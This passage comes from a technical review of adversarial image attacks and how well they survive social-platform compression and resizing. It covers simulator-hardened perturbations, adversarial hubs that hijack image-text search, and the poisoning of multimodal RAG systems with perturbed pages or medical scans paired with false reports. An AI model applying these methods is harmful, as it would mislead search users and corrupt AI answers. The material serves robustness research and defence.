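Facebook's limit of 720 pixels is far below the 2,048 that Liu and colleagues cite. Facebook may have changed its settings, or it may treat pictures uploaded through its programming interface differently. The difference matters to the shop because, if Facebook shrinks pictures by plain averaging, reducing the photograph to 720 pixels cuts a random perturbation of plus or minus 8 to about 1.9 before compression. Liu and colleagues measured quality with 256-pixel pictures, which were too small to trigger either limit. Quality 92 is also the top of the range in the newer study, so a full-size photograph may well be treated more harshly than their test pictures were.

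Dell'Anna and colleagues found that X neither resized nor recompressed pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels. An adversarial image within that size would therefore keep its whole perturbation when uploaded to X, although a crawler or an encoder's software could still damage it later.

The way someone sends a picture can matter as much as the platform. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study that traces generated images to the model that made them, tested WeChat by pasting pictures into a chat, without using the app's "File" or "Original" sending modes. Its results therefore cover only one of several ways to send a picture through WeChat. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2026) found that most of the images it collected online had JPEG qualities of roughly 70 to 95. Facebook's 92 and QQ's 85 fall within that range, while WeChat's 58 is well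 below it, which means much heavier compression.

### A network that imitates Facebook

An attacker who wants to optimise through Facebook's processing needs a gradient for a filter whose formula nobody outside the company knows. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the whole process instead. They uploaded 3,000 adversarial images, downloaded the results, and used the pairs as training examples. Their simulator is

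$$G(x) = \hat{C}_q\bigl(x + \Omega(x)\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the uploaded picture and $\Omega$ is a network that predicts how the platform will change each pixel before compression. $\hat{C}_q$ is JPEG at the platform's usual quality $q$, with Shin and Song's smooth formula in place of rounding. Training adjusts $\Omega$ until $G(x)$ is as close as possible to the file that the platform returned.

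Three thousand pairs were enough for the simulator, which was clearly worse with 1,000 and hardly better with 5,000. The attacker also needs no inside knowledge of the platform, only the time to upload images.

To imitate Facebook's processing, the simulator mostly had to reproduce JPEG compression. On 200 test images, its predictions had a mean squared error of 6.9, compared with 9.9 for the JPEG surrogate alone and 14.3 for the network without the JPEG step. QQ was harder to imitate, with an error of 11.9, and WeChat was much harder, with an error of 206.

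The attacker then optimises the picture for two conditions at once:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\; \lambda\, J\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\, J\bigl(f(G(x+\delta))\bigr)$$

The first term is the attack's score on the raw file, and the second is its score on the simulated download. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives an ordinary attack that does not account for the platform. Lower values put more weight on the downloaded copy, and the researchers recommend a fairly low value. Unlike expectation over transformation (EOT), this method is designed for just one platform, which it models in detail.

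### What came back from Facebook

Liu and colleagues attacked convolutional classifiers whose weights they knew, and counted any wrong label as a success. The Facebook test used 200 ImageNet images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) before and after upload, for standard attacks and for versions hardened with the simulator. Projected gradient descent is an iterative attack that keeps the perturbation within a set size limit at every step.

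| Attack and classifier | Standard, before | Standard, after | Hardened, before | Hardened, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, VGG-19 | 100% | 12.0% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ResNet-50 | 100% | 19.0% | 100% | 70.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Inception v3 | 100% | 26.5% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Projected gradient, VGG-19 | 98.0% | 45.0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| Projected gradient, ResNet-50 | 94.0% | 43.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
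| Projected gradient, Inception v3 | 85.5% | 53.0% | 80.0% | 81.5% |

Extra noise does not explain the hardened images' advantage. The projected-gradient attacks could all change each pixel value by at most 1, the smallest possible whole step. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed limit, so the researchers matched the average distortion of its two versions. That average was equivalent to a typical change of about half a step per pixel value in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

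Facebook changed the pictures far more than the attacker did. In a related test of hardened one-step attacks, which were also limited to changing each pixel value by at most 1, Facebook typically changed each value by nearly 5. More than 90% of those images still fooled VGG-19, so the size of a platform's changes is a poor guide to whether an attack will survive them.

A simpler method does nearly as well on Facebook. Liu and colleagues also tested Shin and Song's JPEG surrogate without the learned network. Projected-gradient images made that way fooled VGG-19 89.5% of the time after upload, against 93% for their own method, a difference of seven images out of 200. The JPEG-only images did much worse before upload, at 68.5% against 99%, but that matters little to someone planting a picture through Facebook.

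The attacker did worse on the other two platforms, despite having a larger budget and a simulator trained on each platform. The success rate of standard projected-gradient images against VGG-19 fell from 100% to 20% on WeChat with a budget of 3, and to 8% on QQ with a budget of 2. The hardened versions still succeeded 64% of the time on WeChat and 60% on QQ. The learned network seems to matter more here, at least on QQ, where the JPEG surrogate alone reached only 26%. On WeChat, the surrogate alone reached 58%, and with one other attack it beat the full simulator.

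The researchers tested only 100 images on WeChat and 50 on QQ. With 50 images, sampling error alone could shift a result of 60% by about 14 points in either direction. They attacked only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly when clean, but they don't report how many clean pictures it mislabelled after the same upload. That number is probably low at quality 92, but at WeChat's 58 it could account for a noticeable part of the 20%.

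### Why the smallest attacks break first

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest distortion that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. It compares the classifier's score for the correct label with its highest score for any other label, and stops increasing the wrong label's lead once it reaches a chosen margin. Liu and colleagues set that margin to zero, so the finished image is just past the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes.

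Suppose the correct label scores 10.0 and the attack raises a wrong label to 10.1. If Facebook's processing shifts the difference by 0.5 in favour of the correct label, the classifier gets the picture right again. A projected-gradient attack keeps going after the wrong label takes the lead, until it has used up its steps, and might leave that label at 14.0. The same shift then reduces its lead from 4.0 to 3.5, and the attack still works.

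Liu and colleagues suggest this is probably why the Carlini-Wagner results fell so steeply. They also observe that their method's advantage over other hardened attacks shrinks as the permitted distortion grows, which fits this explanation because a larger distortion can move an image further from the boundary.

Margin only partly explains which attacks survive, however. On VGG-19, with a budget of 1 for both attacks, a standard one-step attack succeeded 81.5% of the time after upload to Facebook, compared with 45% for the iterative projected gradient attack. The iterative attack would normally have the larger margin on the raw pixels, but its closer fit to those pixels makes it more fragile, as in the early JPEG tests.

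In image search, the cutoff for the first page of results plays the role of a classifier's decision boundary. An attacker who stops as soon as the shop's picture enters the top ten ends up with the same weakness as the Carlini-Wagner attack, because the result has little margin to absorb changes from compression or resizing. Raising the similarity until the perturbation budget runs out leaves more margin.

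### Made for Facebook, posted elsewhere

People copy pictures from one platform to another, and an attacker may not know which copy a crawler will find. Liu and colleagues therefore took images hardened for Facebook and sent them through WeChat and QQ as well, again targeting VGG-19. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) after upload for the standard attack, then for the hardened one. The momentum attack is an iterative method that carries part of each step's direction into the next.

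| Attack | Facebook | WeChat | QQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 12.0%, 70.0% | 16.5%, 37.5% | 12.0%, 46.5% |
| One-step | 81.5%, 90.5% | 31.0%, 43.0% | 36.0%, 46.5% |
| Projected gradient | 45.0%, 93.0% | 19.5%, 25.0% | 21.0%, 26.0% |
| Momentum | 77.5%, 94.5% | 26.0%, 36.5% | 26.5%, 41.0% |

Hardening raised the success rate of projected gradient attacks by 48 points on Facebook and by about 5 on each of the other platforms. The Carlini-Wagner images carried over better, gaining 34.5 points on QQ, the figure the researchers emphasise. But no hardened attack worked even half the time on a platform it was not made for.

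The quality factors don't fully account for this. QQ's usual quality of 85 is much closer to Facebook's 92 than to WeChat's 58, yet QQ did almost as much damage as WeChat. QQ may also filter or resize images or treat colour differently, or its quality may vary widely around the usual value. Whatever the cause, testing an attack with JPEG compression can't replace uploading it to the platform. *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning* concludes from simulated compression alone that its perturbations can survive the processing of major social platforms, but the QQ result is a reason to doubt that.

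Simulated tests show the same kind of mismatch between single operations. In *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2025) optimised perturbations to stop a face-swapping model from copying a person's identity. They prepared each set of images for one operation and tested it on 30. The score measures how similar the swapped face is to the real person, so a lower score means better protection. An unprotected photograph scores 0.52. Perturbations prepared for random noise scored 0.27 to 0.32 when the test added noise, but 0.52 to 0.53 when it blurred the picture, about the same as an unprotected photograph. Those prepared for a blur that simply averages neighbouring pixels worked more broadly, scoring 0.24 to 0.38 on blur, noise and colour changes.

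Yao and colleagues conclude that the usual form of EOT wastes effort on easy cases because it draws transformations with equal probability. They trained a second network to choose which transformations to train on for each picture, and report 26% better average robustness than earlier methods. An earlier method they describe, DF-RAP, trains its simulator on the compression of several platforms at once. This addresses the cross-platform problem more directly, but probably gives weaker results on each single platform.

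### A second round of processing

An adversarial image that survives upload to Facebook still has to pass through the search engine's own software. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this in their study of defences. They took images that had already been through Facebook, either compressed them again at quality 75 or resized them by a random amount and padded the edges, and then classified them with ResNet-50.

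| Attack | After Facebook | Then JPEG at quality 75 | Or random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, standard | 19.0% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, hardened | 70.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% |
| Projected gradient, standard | 43.5% | 19.5% | 23.5% |
| Projected gradient, hardened | 88.5% | 39.5% | 41.5% |

One more ordinary step cut the success of the hardened projected-gradient attack by more than half. The attacker had not prepared for that step, and a perturbation budget of only 1 left little margin. A crawler that saves at quality 95, as img2dataset does by default, would weaken the attack less through compression, but it would also shrink a typical photograph much more than this test did.

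A picture that people share repeatedly goes through more processing than one uploaded once. To build a test for detectors of synthetic images, *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) sent 20,000 pictures through Telegram, WeChat, Facebook, QQ, WhatsApp, X, Instagram and Tinder, transmitting each picture two to six times. None of the pictures were adversarial, but testing adversarial images this way would be more realistic than uploading them once.

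### Photographs perturbed for privacy

Much of the recent research on surviving upload comes from people trying to protect photographs rather than attack a search engine. Someone might add a perturbation to a portrait before posting it, so that face search cannot link it to their other pictures. They face the same technical problem as the shop, because the platform processes the portrait before anyone searches with it.

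*Three-in-One* (Lv, Tang and colleagues, 2024) is the experiment closest to image search. It attacks face retrieval systems that reduce each picture to a 64-bit code and rank pictures by how many bits differ. The attacker computes a single pattern and adds it to every photograph, with a perturbation budget of 16. The aim is to stop a protected photograph from retrieving other pictures of the same person when it is used as a query.

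The researchers uploaded 84 images per method by hand to Facebook, WeChat and Weibo, a Chinese social network, and then downloaded them. The table gives mean average precision for Facebook, where a low score means the protection works. The attacker optimised each pattern on a system built on the network VGG16 and had no access to the one built on ResNet50. TOAP is the researchers' own method. DHTA and UTAP are earlier methods, and the researchers adapted DHTA to produce a single pattern.

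| Pattern | VGG16, before | VGG16, after | ResNet50, before | ResNet50, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 83.0 | 88.6 | 83.2 |
| DHTA | 53.9 | 80.9 | 46.4 | 79.1 |
| UTAP | 7.6 | 16.4 | 21.7 | 39.8 |
| TOAP | 4.6 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 26.7 |

Uploading to Facebook removed nearly all of DHTA's effect, but TOAP kept most of its effect, even on the system the attacker had never used. The scores before upload come from 1,400 queries and the scores after upload from a much smaller set, so small differences between them mean little. The difference between DHTA and TOAP is far too large to be chance.

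TOAP also relies on a simulator, which processes overlapping tiles of the picture separately and then the whole picture. Lv and colleagues started from a network trained for DF-RAP, then alternated between improving the perturbation against the simulator and retraining the simulator to remove it. This avoids the thousands of uploads that Liu and colleagues needed, and it may make the simulator harsher than any real platform in some respects.

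Other factors besides the simulator also helped. UTAP has no simulator, yet it survived fairly well on Facebook and almost as well as TOAP on Weibo, where the two scored 25.5 and 21.7 on ResNet50. Both methods look for one pattern that works on thousands of faces, so the pattern can't closely fit the pixels of any single picture. The budget was also 16 times as large as in most of the Facebook tests by Liu and colleagues.

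Hiding a face from search is easier than what the shop is trying to do. The protected portrait's code only has to move away from the codes of the person's other pictures, in any direction, whereas the code of the shop's photograph has to move toward particular queries and stay there. These results are good evidence that a perturbation can still disrupt retrieval after a real upload, but weaker evidence that it can still make an image match chosen queries.

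The pictures were also small. Lv and colleagues resized every face to 224 by 224 pixels, well below the size at which Facebook shrinks a picture. *PREEMPT* (2026), which tests protective perturbations under simulated edits, found that cropping and resizing weakened them most, while JPEG compression and blurring had comparatively little effect. If the same holds on real platforms, the upload experiments have mostly left out the most damaging step, resizing by the platform.

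*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) uploaded 20 photographs of ordinary, varied sizes to Facebook, Instagram, WeChat, QQ and Micro-blog, and its protection still worked against commercial face recognition. But this method synthesises a changed face instead of adding faint noise, so the platforms had no fragile perturbation to remove.

Few studies of protective perturbations test them with a real upload. In *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026) note that evaluations in their field often neglect even simulated compression. Still, designers increasingly plan for compression. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) treats surviving a platform's processing as a separate requirement from fooling an unknown model, and describes several methods that move the perturbation into frequency bands that compression tends to preserve.

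## Do attacks on image-text retrievers survive the same steps?

Most of the upload experiments counted any wrong answer from a classifier as a success. Attacks on an image-text retriever, such as a search system built on CLIP, are less likely to survive processing because a planted picture must score higher than the genuine pictures competing for the same query. It can keep most of its effect after processing and still fall in the ranking.

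### How a small loss costs first place

Suppose someone searches for "dog catching a frisbee" in a gallery that holds two matching photographs and an advertisement for phone cases. Before the attack, the advertisement's similarity to the query is 0.10. The attacker raises it to 0.34, and the pipeline then compresses the file. All the numbers are invented, and for simplicity the photographs' scores stay constant.

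| Picture | No compression | Mild compression | Strong compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed advertisement | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Dog leaping for a frisbee | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Dog carrying a frisbee | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Rank of the advertisement | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The attack added 0.24 to the advertisement's score. Mild compression removes a sixth of that gain, but the advertisement drops to second place. Strong compression removes 29% of the gain, and the advertisement drops to last place.

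The attacker's safety margin for a place in the top k results is

$$m_k = s(q,a) - s_{(k)}(q)$$

where $s(q,a)$ is the similarity between the query and the planted picture, and $s_{(k)}(q)$ is the kth-highest similarity among all the other pictures. The planted picture stays in the top k as long as processing costs it less than $m_k$. In the example, the margin is 0.03 for first place and 0.06 for the top two.

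A classifier also picks the highest score, but from a fixed list of labels that the attacker can often obtain in advance. In a retriever, an adversarial image competes with the other pictures in the gallery, which the attacker usually can't see and which change as the operator adds more. A larger gallery is likely to contain a better genuine match for a query, so the same attack has a smaller margin.

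Margins also shrink when the pictures look alike. Chest X-rays are an extreme case, because anatomy varies little from person to person. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that the embeddings of such images cluster tightly, so many of them lie close to any query. A small loss of similarity could then move a planted X-ray many places down the ranking.

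An attack on a model that gives a numerical score can weaken without failing. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, perturbed figures in scientific papers to make AI reviewers rate the papers higher, and the total of eight review scores rose by an average of 12.2 points. After resizing and JPEG compression, the rise was still 8.9 points, 27% smaller. That loss is slightly less than the one that put the advertisement in last place.

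### One hub against 25,000 captions

The most detailed results for image-text search come from the study of adversarial hubs by Zhang and colleagues, first posted in December 2024 and later revised. The attacker, who knows the encoder's weights, aims the planted picture at the average embedding of 100 sample captions:

$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

Here each $q_i$ is a caption's embedding, scaled to length one. The optimisation takes 1,000 steps, with a perturbation budget of 16.

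The researchers made 100 hubs this way for ImageBind, an open encoder that handles images, text, audio and other kinds of data. They added each one separately to a gallery of 5,000 photographs from MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures. On average, a hub was the top result for 85.1% of the 25,000 captions and appeared in the top ten for 99.0%.

Aiming at the average works because it raises the hub's mean similarity to all the sample captions at once. If $v$ is the hub's embedding, then

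$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(v,q_i) = \lVert c\rVert\,\cos(v,c)$$

The length of $c$, $\lVert c\rVert$, is greater when the captions' embeddings are more alike. If it is 0.6 and the hub's cosine with $c$ is 0.9, the hub's mean similarity to the captions is $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. If compression lowers the cosine to 0.6, the mean falls to 0.36. The hub might then still rank first for captions with no good match in the gallery, but rank below genuine photographs for the rest.

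In these tests, Zhang and colleagues varied the perturbation budget but not the strength of compression. Varying the budget gives a rough idea of what a weaker hub can do. The table shows the share of captions for which an ImageBind hub ranked at or near the top.

| Perturbation budget | Top result | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
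| 32 | 90.5% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |

Halving the budget from 16 to 8 reduces how often the hub ranks first by 22 percentage points, but reduces how often it ranks in the top ten by fewer than 3. If compression weakened a hub by a similar amount, most people searching would still see it on the first page. But compression could easily do more damage, because it removes parts of the perturbation whether or not the attack depends on them, whereas the attacker optimises a budget-8 hub to make the best use of its smaller changes.

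Raising the budget above 16 adds little to the success of the unprocessed image, but it might still be worthwhile for an attacker who expects compression.

The exact position of the embedding matters too. Aiming hubs at the single most central caption instead of the average cut the top-result rate to 11.8%, so even a very typical caption evidently represents the others poorly. Processing that moved a hub's embedding away from the average could therefore weaken the attack, depending on the direction of the move as well as its size.

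### Hubs optimised for processing

Zhang and colleagues also considered whether a search operator could defend itself by transforming images with JPEG compression, blurring, colour changes, mirror flips, perspective changes and random affine transformations, which can shift, rotate, stretch or slant a picture. When they optimised hubs to withstand these changes, using the idea behind expectation over transformation (EOT), the hubs still reached a top-result rate of 24.6%.

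The paper doesn't state whether the researchers also transformed the images during the test, so 24.6% may not be the survival rate that an attacker would want to know. If they did transform them, the hardened hubs came first for about a quarter of captions after fairly severe processing. If they didn't, 24.6% only measures how much success the attacker gives up in the unprocessed file to gain durability, and the rate after processing could be lower.

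Even if the test included the transformations, the fall from 85.1% to 24.6% would combine the effectiveness lost by preparing a hub for many kinds of processing with the damage from the processing itself. Separating them would take four measurements, as in Shin and Song's JPEG experiments, with ordinary and hardened hubs each tested before and after the same transformations.

The transformations were also a poor imitation of web ingestion. A platform that recompresses and shrinks a photograph has no reason to mirror it or change its perspective. An attacker who prepared only for JPEG and resizing would have fewer transformations to allow for, and might do better than 24.6%. But the list doesn't include repeated compression or a large reduction in size, either of which could disrupt the attack more than the ones tested.

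A rate of 24.6% would still be high for a spammer. One picture would rank first for about 6,150 of 25,000 captions, some 60 times as many as the top naturally occurring hub did.

The defence makes ordinary searches less accurate. The same kinds of transformation reduced R@1 for genuine pictures by "an average of 14.1%" across the encoders. The paper doesn't specify whether this is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Without transformations, the four encoders ranked the right photograph first for an average of 36.0% of captions. A relative fall would leave 30.9%, a loss of about one correct first result in seven. A fall of 14.1 points would leave 21.9%, a loss of about two in five.

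An operator can also adjust the similarity scores without changing the pictures. Query-bank normalisation, a method designed for hubs that arise without an attack, uses a stored set of sample queries. If a gallery picture ranks highly for any of them, the system treats it as a possible hub and divides its score by a measure of how closely it resembles the sample queries it matches best. This lowers the score of a picture that resembles many queries more than that of a picture that matches only a few. Unlike the image transformations, this method tends to improve results for genuine pictures.

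Score normalisation doesn't stop a hub aimed at one subject, because the stored queries may not include that subject. Zhang and colleagues found that such hubs got past the defence even when the attacker hadn't prepared for it. An earlier version of their study tested these hubs on ImageBind with five subjects, including Spotify and LeBron James. For each subject, the researchers optimised a hub on ten captions and tested it on ten others. The hub ranked first for all the test captions, but for only 3.1% of unrelated captions on average.

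The shop from the earlier sections would probably prefer such a hub, since it wants buyers who are searching for things related to its product. But the researchers chose subjects that no MS COCO caption mentions, so the gallery probably held few good matches. A hub with so little competition has a wide margin, so it can lose some similarity to compression and still outrank the other images. A hub aimed at "running shoes" would have a much smaller margin, because it would compete with many genuine pictures of running shoes on the web.

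### When the attacker has the wrong encoder

In the tests so far, the attacker knew the weights of the search system's encoder. In another test, Zhang and colleagues treated each of four encoders in turn as unknown and optimised hubs on the other three together. They also tried a query-based attack, which submits up to 100,000 trial images to the target and keeps changes that raise the similarity, without using a substitute encoder. The table gives the results for text queries on MS COCO, with a budget of 16.

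| Unknown encoder | Transfer, top result | Transfer, top ten | Transfer, median rank | Query-based, top result | Query-based, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 98.2% | 1 | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 76.2% | 98.1% | 1 | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 1.1% | 597 | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP-ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 764 | 5.0% | 23.4% |

The two high transfer rates are weak evidence that hubs work on unfamiliar encoders. ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of the transformer version of CLIP and adds other kinds of data to it. OpenCLIP-ViT was one of the three substitutes used to attack ImageBind, and ImageBind was one of the three used to attack OpenCLIP-ViT, so in both cases the attacker already had a model very close to the target.

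Against the other two encoders, the hubs almost never reached the top ten. Their median ranks of 597 and 764 are much better than the roughly 2,500 expected by chance in a gallery of this size, but that doesn't help an advertiser, because hardly anyone looks that far down the results. The attack therefore fails against these encoders even before the images are compressed.

The query-based attack did better than the transfer attack where transfer failed, but worse elsewhere. It needs the target's embedding of each trial image, which most search engines don't reveal. A retailer that rents its encoder from a cloud company is more exposed, because an attacker may be able to rent the same one. The study's example is Google's Vertex AI embeddings, which it reports Wayfair uses. If the rented service also resizes images, every trial image goes through that resizing, so the attack accounts for it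 even if the attacker doesn't know how it works.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an image search application from Pinecone, which sells a database for embeddings. The application uses a private variant of CLIP, and the researchers optimised their hubs on the public OpenCLIP-ViT. The gallery held 200 photographs of birds, and the queries were other bird photographs. A hub came first for 7.5% of queries and appeared in the top five for 31.7%, compared with about 0.5% and 2.5% expected by chance. Both the unfamiliar encoder and the application's own image preparation could have weakened the hubs, and the test can't separate the two effects.

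The score may be low partly because the queries are pictures. Two photographs of the same species tend to have very similar embeddings, which leaves little room for a hub to score higher than a real match. In the earlier version of the study, when the attacker knew the weights of OpenCLIP-ViT, a hub came first for 5.2% of bird queries but reached the top ten for 92.3%.

An attacker may also misjudge what people will search for. Hubs optimised on descriptions of videos ranked first for 35.8% of MS COCO captions, compared with 10.6% for hubs optimised on descriptions of sounds and 4.8% for those optimised on text from the bird collection. These hubs start with a smaller margin for many queries, so compression would probably remove more of their successes.

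### Poisoned document collections

Researchers have recently attacked retrieval-augmented generation systems, which search a collection before a language model answers a question. The attacker plants an item that the search will find and that will mislead the model. A planted image has to survive any processing before indexing, just as it would in a search engine.

Some of these systems store every page of a document as a picture. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) planted one page, perturbed with a budget of 8, in a collection of 1,000. They optimised it both to match the chosen questions and to make the model that read it give a chosen answer. The table shows how often the page ranked first when the attacker knew all the weights, with ranges across three answering models.

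| Encoder | One chosen question | Five related questions | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 100% | 80–88% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 12–20% | 0% |
| GME | 60–80% | 20–24% | 0% |

CLIP-L is a large version of the 2021 model. ColPali and GME are newer encoders suited to document search, and they were much harder to attack. The planted page still reached the top five for a single question in at least 80% of runs on ColPali and in all runs on GME. Each combination had only five runs, so one run changes a figure in the first column by 20 percentage points.

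The study suggests that the difference comes from how the encoders arrange their embeddings. In CLIP-L, text and images occupy separate regions, so even a page that answers a question well is some distance from it. A planted page whose embedding lies in the text region can then outscore every genuine page. ColPali and GME have hardly any such gap, which makes it harder for one page to match every query. If that is right, the margin that protects an attack on CLIP from compression is partly due to a weakness of CLIP, and attacks on newer encoders will have a smaller margin.

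ColPali's scoring method also helps it resist the attack. It compares each part of the question with many parts of the page and counts only the best match. When the researchers replaced the best match with an average, the share of questions for which an all-purpose planted page ranked first rose from 0% to 25%.

Shereen and colleagues leave the effect of JPEG compression before indexing to future work, so their results cover only pages that had not been recompressed. In another test, they reworded the questions after the attacker had finished the page, which shifts the question's embedding slightly. Most results stayed the same, but on ColPali the top-result rate for a single question fell from 60% to 20%, which suggests that the attack had succeeded there by a thin margin. Compression shifts the page's embedding instead, and a shift of similar size could have a similar effect.

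JPEG compression may also remove much of a perturbation added to a document page. Much of a typical page is blank white, and an attacker can only darken white pixels. Suppose each pixel in a blank block is either unchanged or darkened by 8, at random. The typical change to each of the block's 64 coefficients is then about 4. At quality 75, with the standard step sizes for brightness, that exceeds half a rounding step for only eight coefficients, all of which represent coarse patterns. Most of the finer changes would round to zero, because a blank block has no detail to push a coefficient closer to a rounding boundary. This is a reason to expect heavy losses, but it doesn't establish them, because an optimised perturbation isn't random and the attacker could concentrate on text and charts.

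Here too, the results depended on what the attacker knew. A page optimised using neither the target system's encoder nor its answering model never reached the top five. Pages with readable text, made by image generators without access to any model weights, did considerably better for single questions.

Yang and colleagues attacked medical systems that store scans with text reports and find records by comparing a patient's scan with the stored ones. They sorted sample scans into 40 groups with similar embeddings, then perturbed one scan per group to match the group's centre, with a budget of 16. Each planted scan came with a subtly false report. With CLIP as the retriever, GPT-4o's accuracy on true-or-false questions about one set of chest X-rays fell to 77.9%, from an average of 89.6% with a clean collection. On another set, it fell only from 37.8% to 36.8%. These figures reflect both the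 altered scans and the false reports, so they don't show how much of the effect depends on the pixels.

*Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of planting an image paired with false text. In the first, the image and text appear to match, and the attacker perturbs the image so that the search finds it. In the second, they need not match, and the attacker can work without access to the retriever. With five planted pairs per question in a collection of 481,782, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the attacker's answer 94% of the time under the first method and 98% under the second.

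The study then tested purification, which tries to remove adversarial changes from images. It worked well against the perturbed pictures but had little effect on the second method, and it needed a lot of computing power. An operator who recompresses every upload might see a similar pattern while using much less computing power, because JPEG can damage a finely tuned perturbation but leaves the picture's visible content and accompanying text intact.

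## Have adversarial images fooled live search engines?

Adversarial images have fooled live search engines, but apparently only as queries. Since 2018, researchers have searched with altered pictures on Google, Bing, Yandex, TinEye, Baidu and the shopping services Taobao and JD, and have changed the results. None of them reports putting an altered picture on the web and waiting for an engine to crawl and index it, as the shop in the earlier sections would have to do.

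A search engine has to decode a query picture and almost certainly resizes it, though outsiders can't see this processing. These tests therefore show that some perturbations survive a real engine's processing. They can't give a survival rate, because tests on live engines measure success only after processing, and nobody outside the company can see whether an attack would have worked without it.

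### Early tests on Google

In *Fooling Image Search Engine*, a 20-minute talk at the DEF CON China security conference in May 2018, Huang, Liang and Gong described attacks on SIFT and SURF. These two older methods find a picture's key points (distinctive spots such as corners) and match pictures that share many of them. The researchers removed key points, added false ones, or put a frame full of false ones around the picture. In their abstract, they report evading Google's image search while keeping the picture usable, and demonstrating "the possibility" of steering the search to a chosen target. The talk is evidence that evasion was possible, but the abstract doesn't give the number of images, the success rate or the size of the changes.

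The first test with a count came a year later, in *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019). They computed a single pattern that disrupts searches when added to almost any photograph. While optimising the pattern, they randomly resized it and the photographs to between 256 and 1,024 pixels. In offline tests on two networks, patterns optimised this way cut retrieval scores by 57% and 64%, compared with 25% and 30% for patterns optimised at 1,024 pixels only.

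They then searched Google Images with 100 photographs of Oxford and Paris landmarks, with and without a pattern. On average, 62.85% of the pictures returned for the clean photograph were missing from the results for the altered one. The paper limits how much each pixel can change but does not state the limit.

More than a third of the original results still appeared after the attack, and a picture counted as missing even if Google had replaced it with an equally good one of the same building, so the figure doesn't show that the attack fooled Google on 63 photographs out of 100. In the printed examples, though, the new results were clearly wrong, and for one photograph Google's suggested keyword changed from "monochrome" to "tree".

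The test also lacked a control. Google might have dropped some of the same results if the researchers had added random noise or just saved the photograph again. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019) reports that random noise alone changed Google's result for a photograph of a cat. Li, Ji and colleagues' offline results are another reason for caution. When they tested a pattern on a different type of network from the one they had optimised it on, retrieval scores fell by only 8% to 24%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a 63% loss on an unknown engine is larger than one would expect from those figures.

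### Attacks on image fingerprints

Many reverse image search systems use a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The common version, pHash, shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, applies a cosine transform and keeps the 64 lowest-frequency coefficients. It then records a 1 for each coefficient above the median and a 0 for each one below. Two pictures match if few of their 64 bits differ.

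Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, altered pictures so that about a third of the hash's bits changed. Such changes should survive compression and resizing fairly well. The hash ignores fine detail, so only coarse changes can affect it, and JPEG and averaging preserve those. To save computing time, the researchers also optimised the noise on a small grid, such as 32 by 32, and enlarged it to fit the picture, which made it smoother still. They kept the picture similar to the original according to a measure designed to match human perception, rather than setting a fixed limit on the change to each pixel.

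The main live test used 50 photographs of faces that were already on many websites. The researchers optimised the images on their own copy of pHash, without feedback from the engines, and checked the first 50 results of each search by hand. The table shows how often a true copy of the photograph appeared in the top ten, and what share of the results was irrelevant.

| Engine | Copy found, original | Copy found, altered | Irrelevant, original | Irrelevant, altered |
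|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

The attack clearly worked on TinEye. On Google, the number of photographs with a copy in the top ten fell from 48 to 18. Hao and colleagues also report a 100% success rate on Bing, but Bing had found only 17 of the 50 unaltered photographs, so the attack caused at most 17 of the failures. Yandex returned far more results than before, and most of the extra ones were irrelevant.

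Besides adding pixel noise, the researchers stretched each photograph to 1.24 times its width and trimmed it back to its original size, which cuts off about a fifth of the picture. In an earlier, smaller test with five photographs, a stretch of 1.1 and slightly weaker noise, Google found a copy of every photograph when the attack used pHash. The stretch increased much more between the two tests than the noise did, so it may explain much of the later success. The live test compared only the originals with the finished attack images, so it can't separate the effects of stretching and noise. The researchers also didn't know whether Google was using a perceptual hash.

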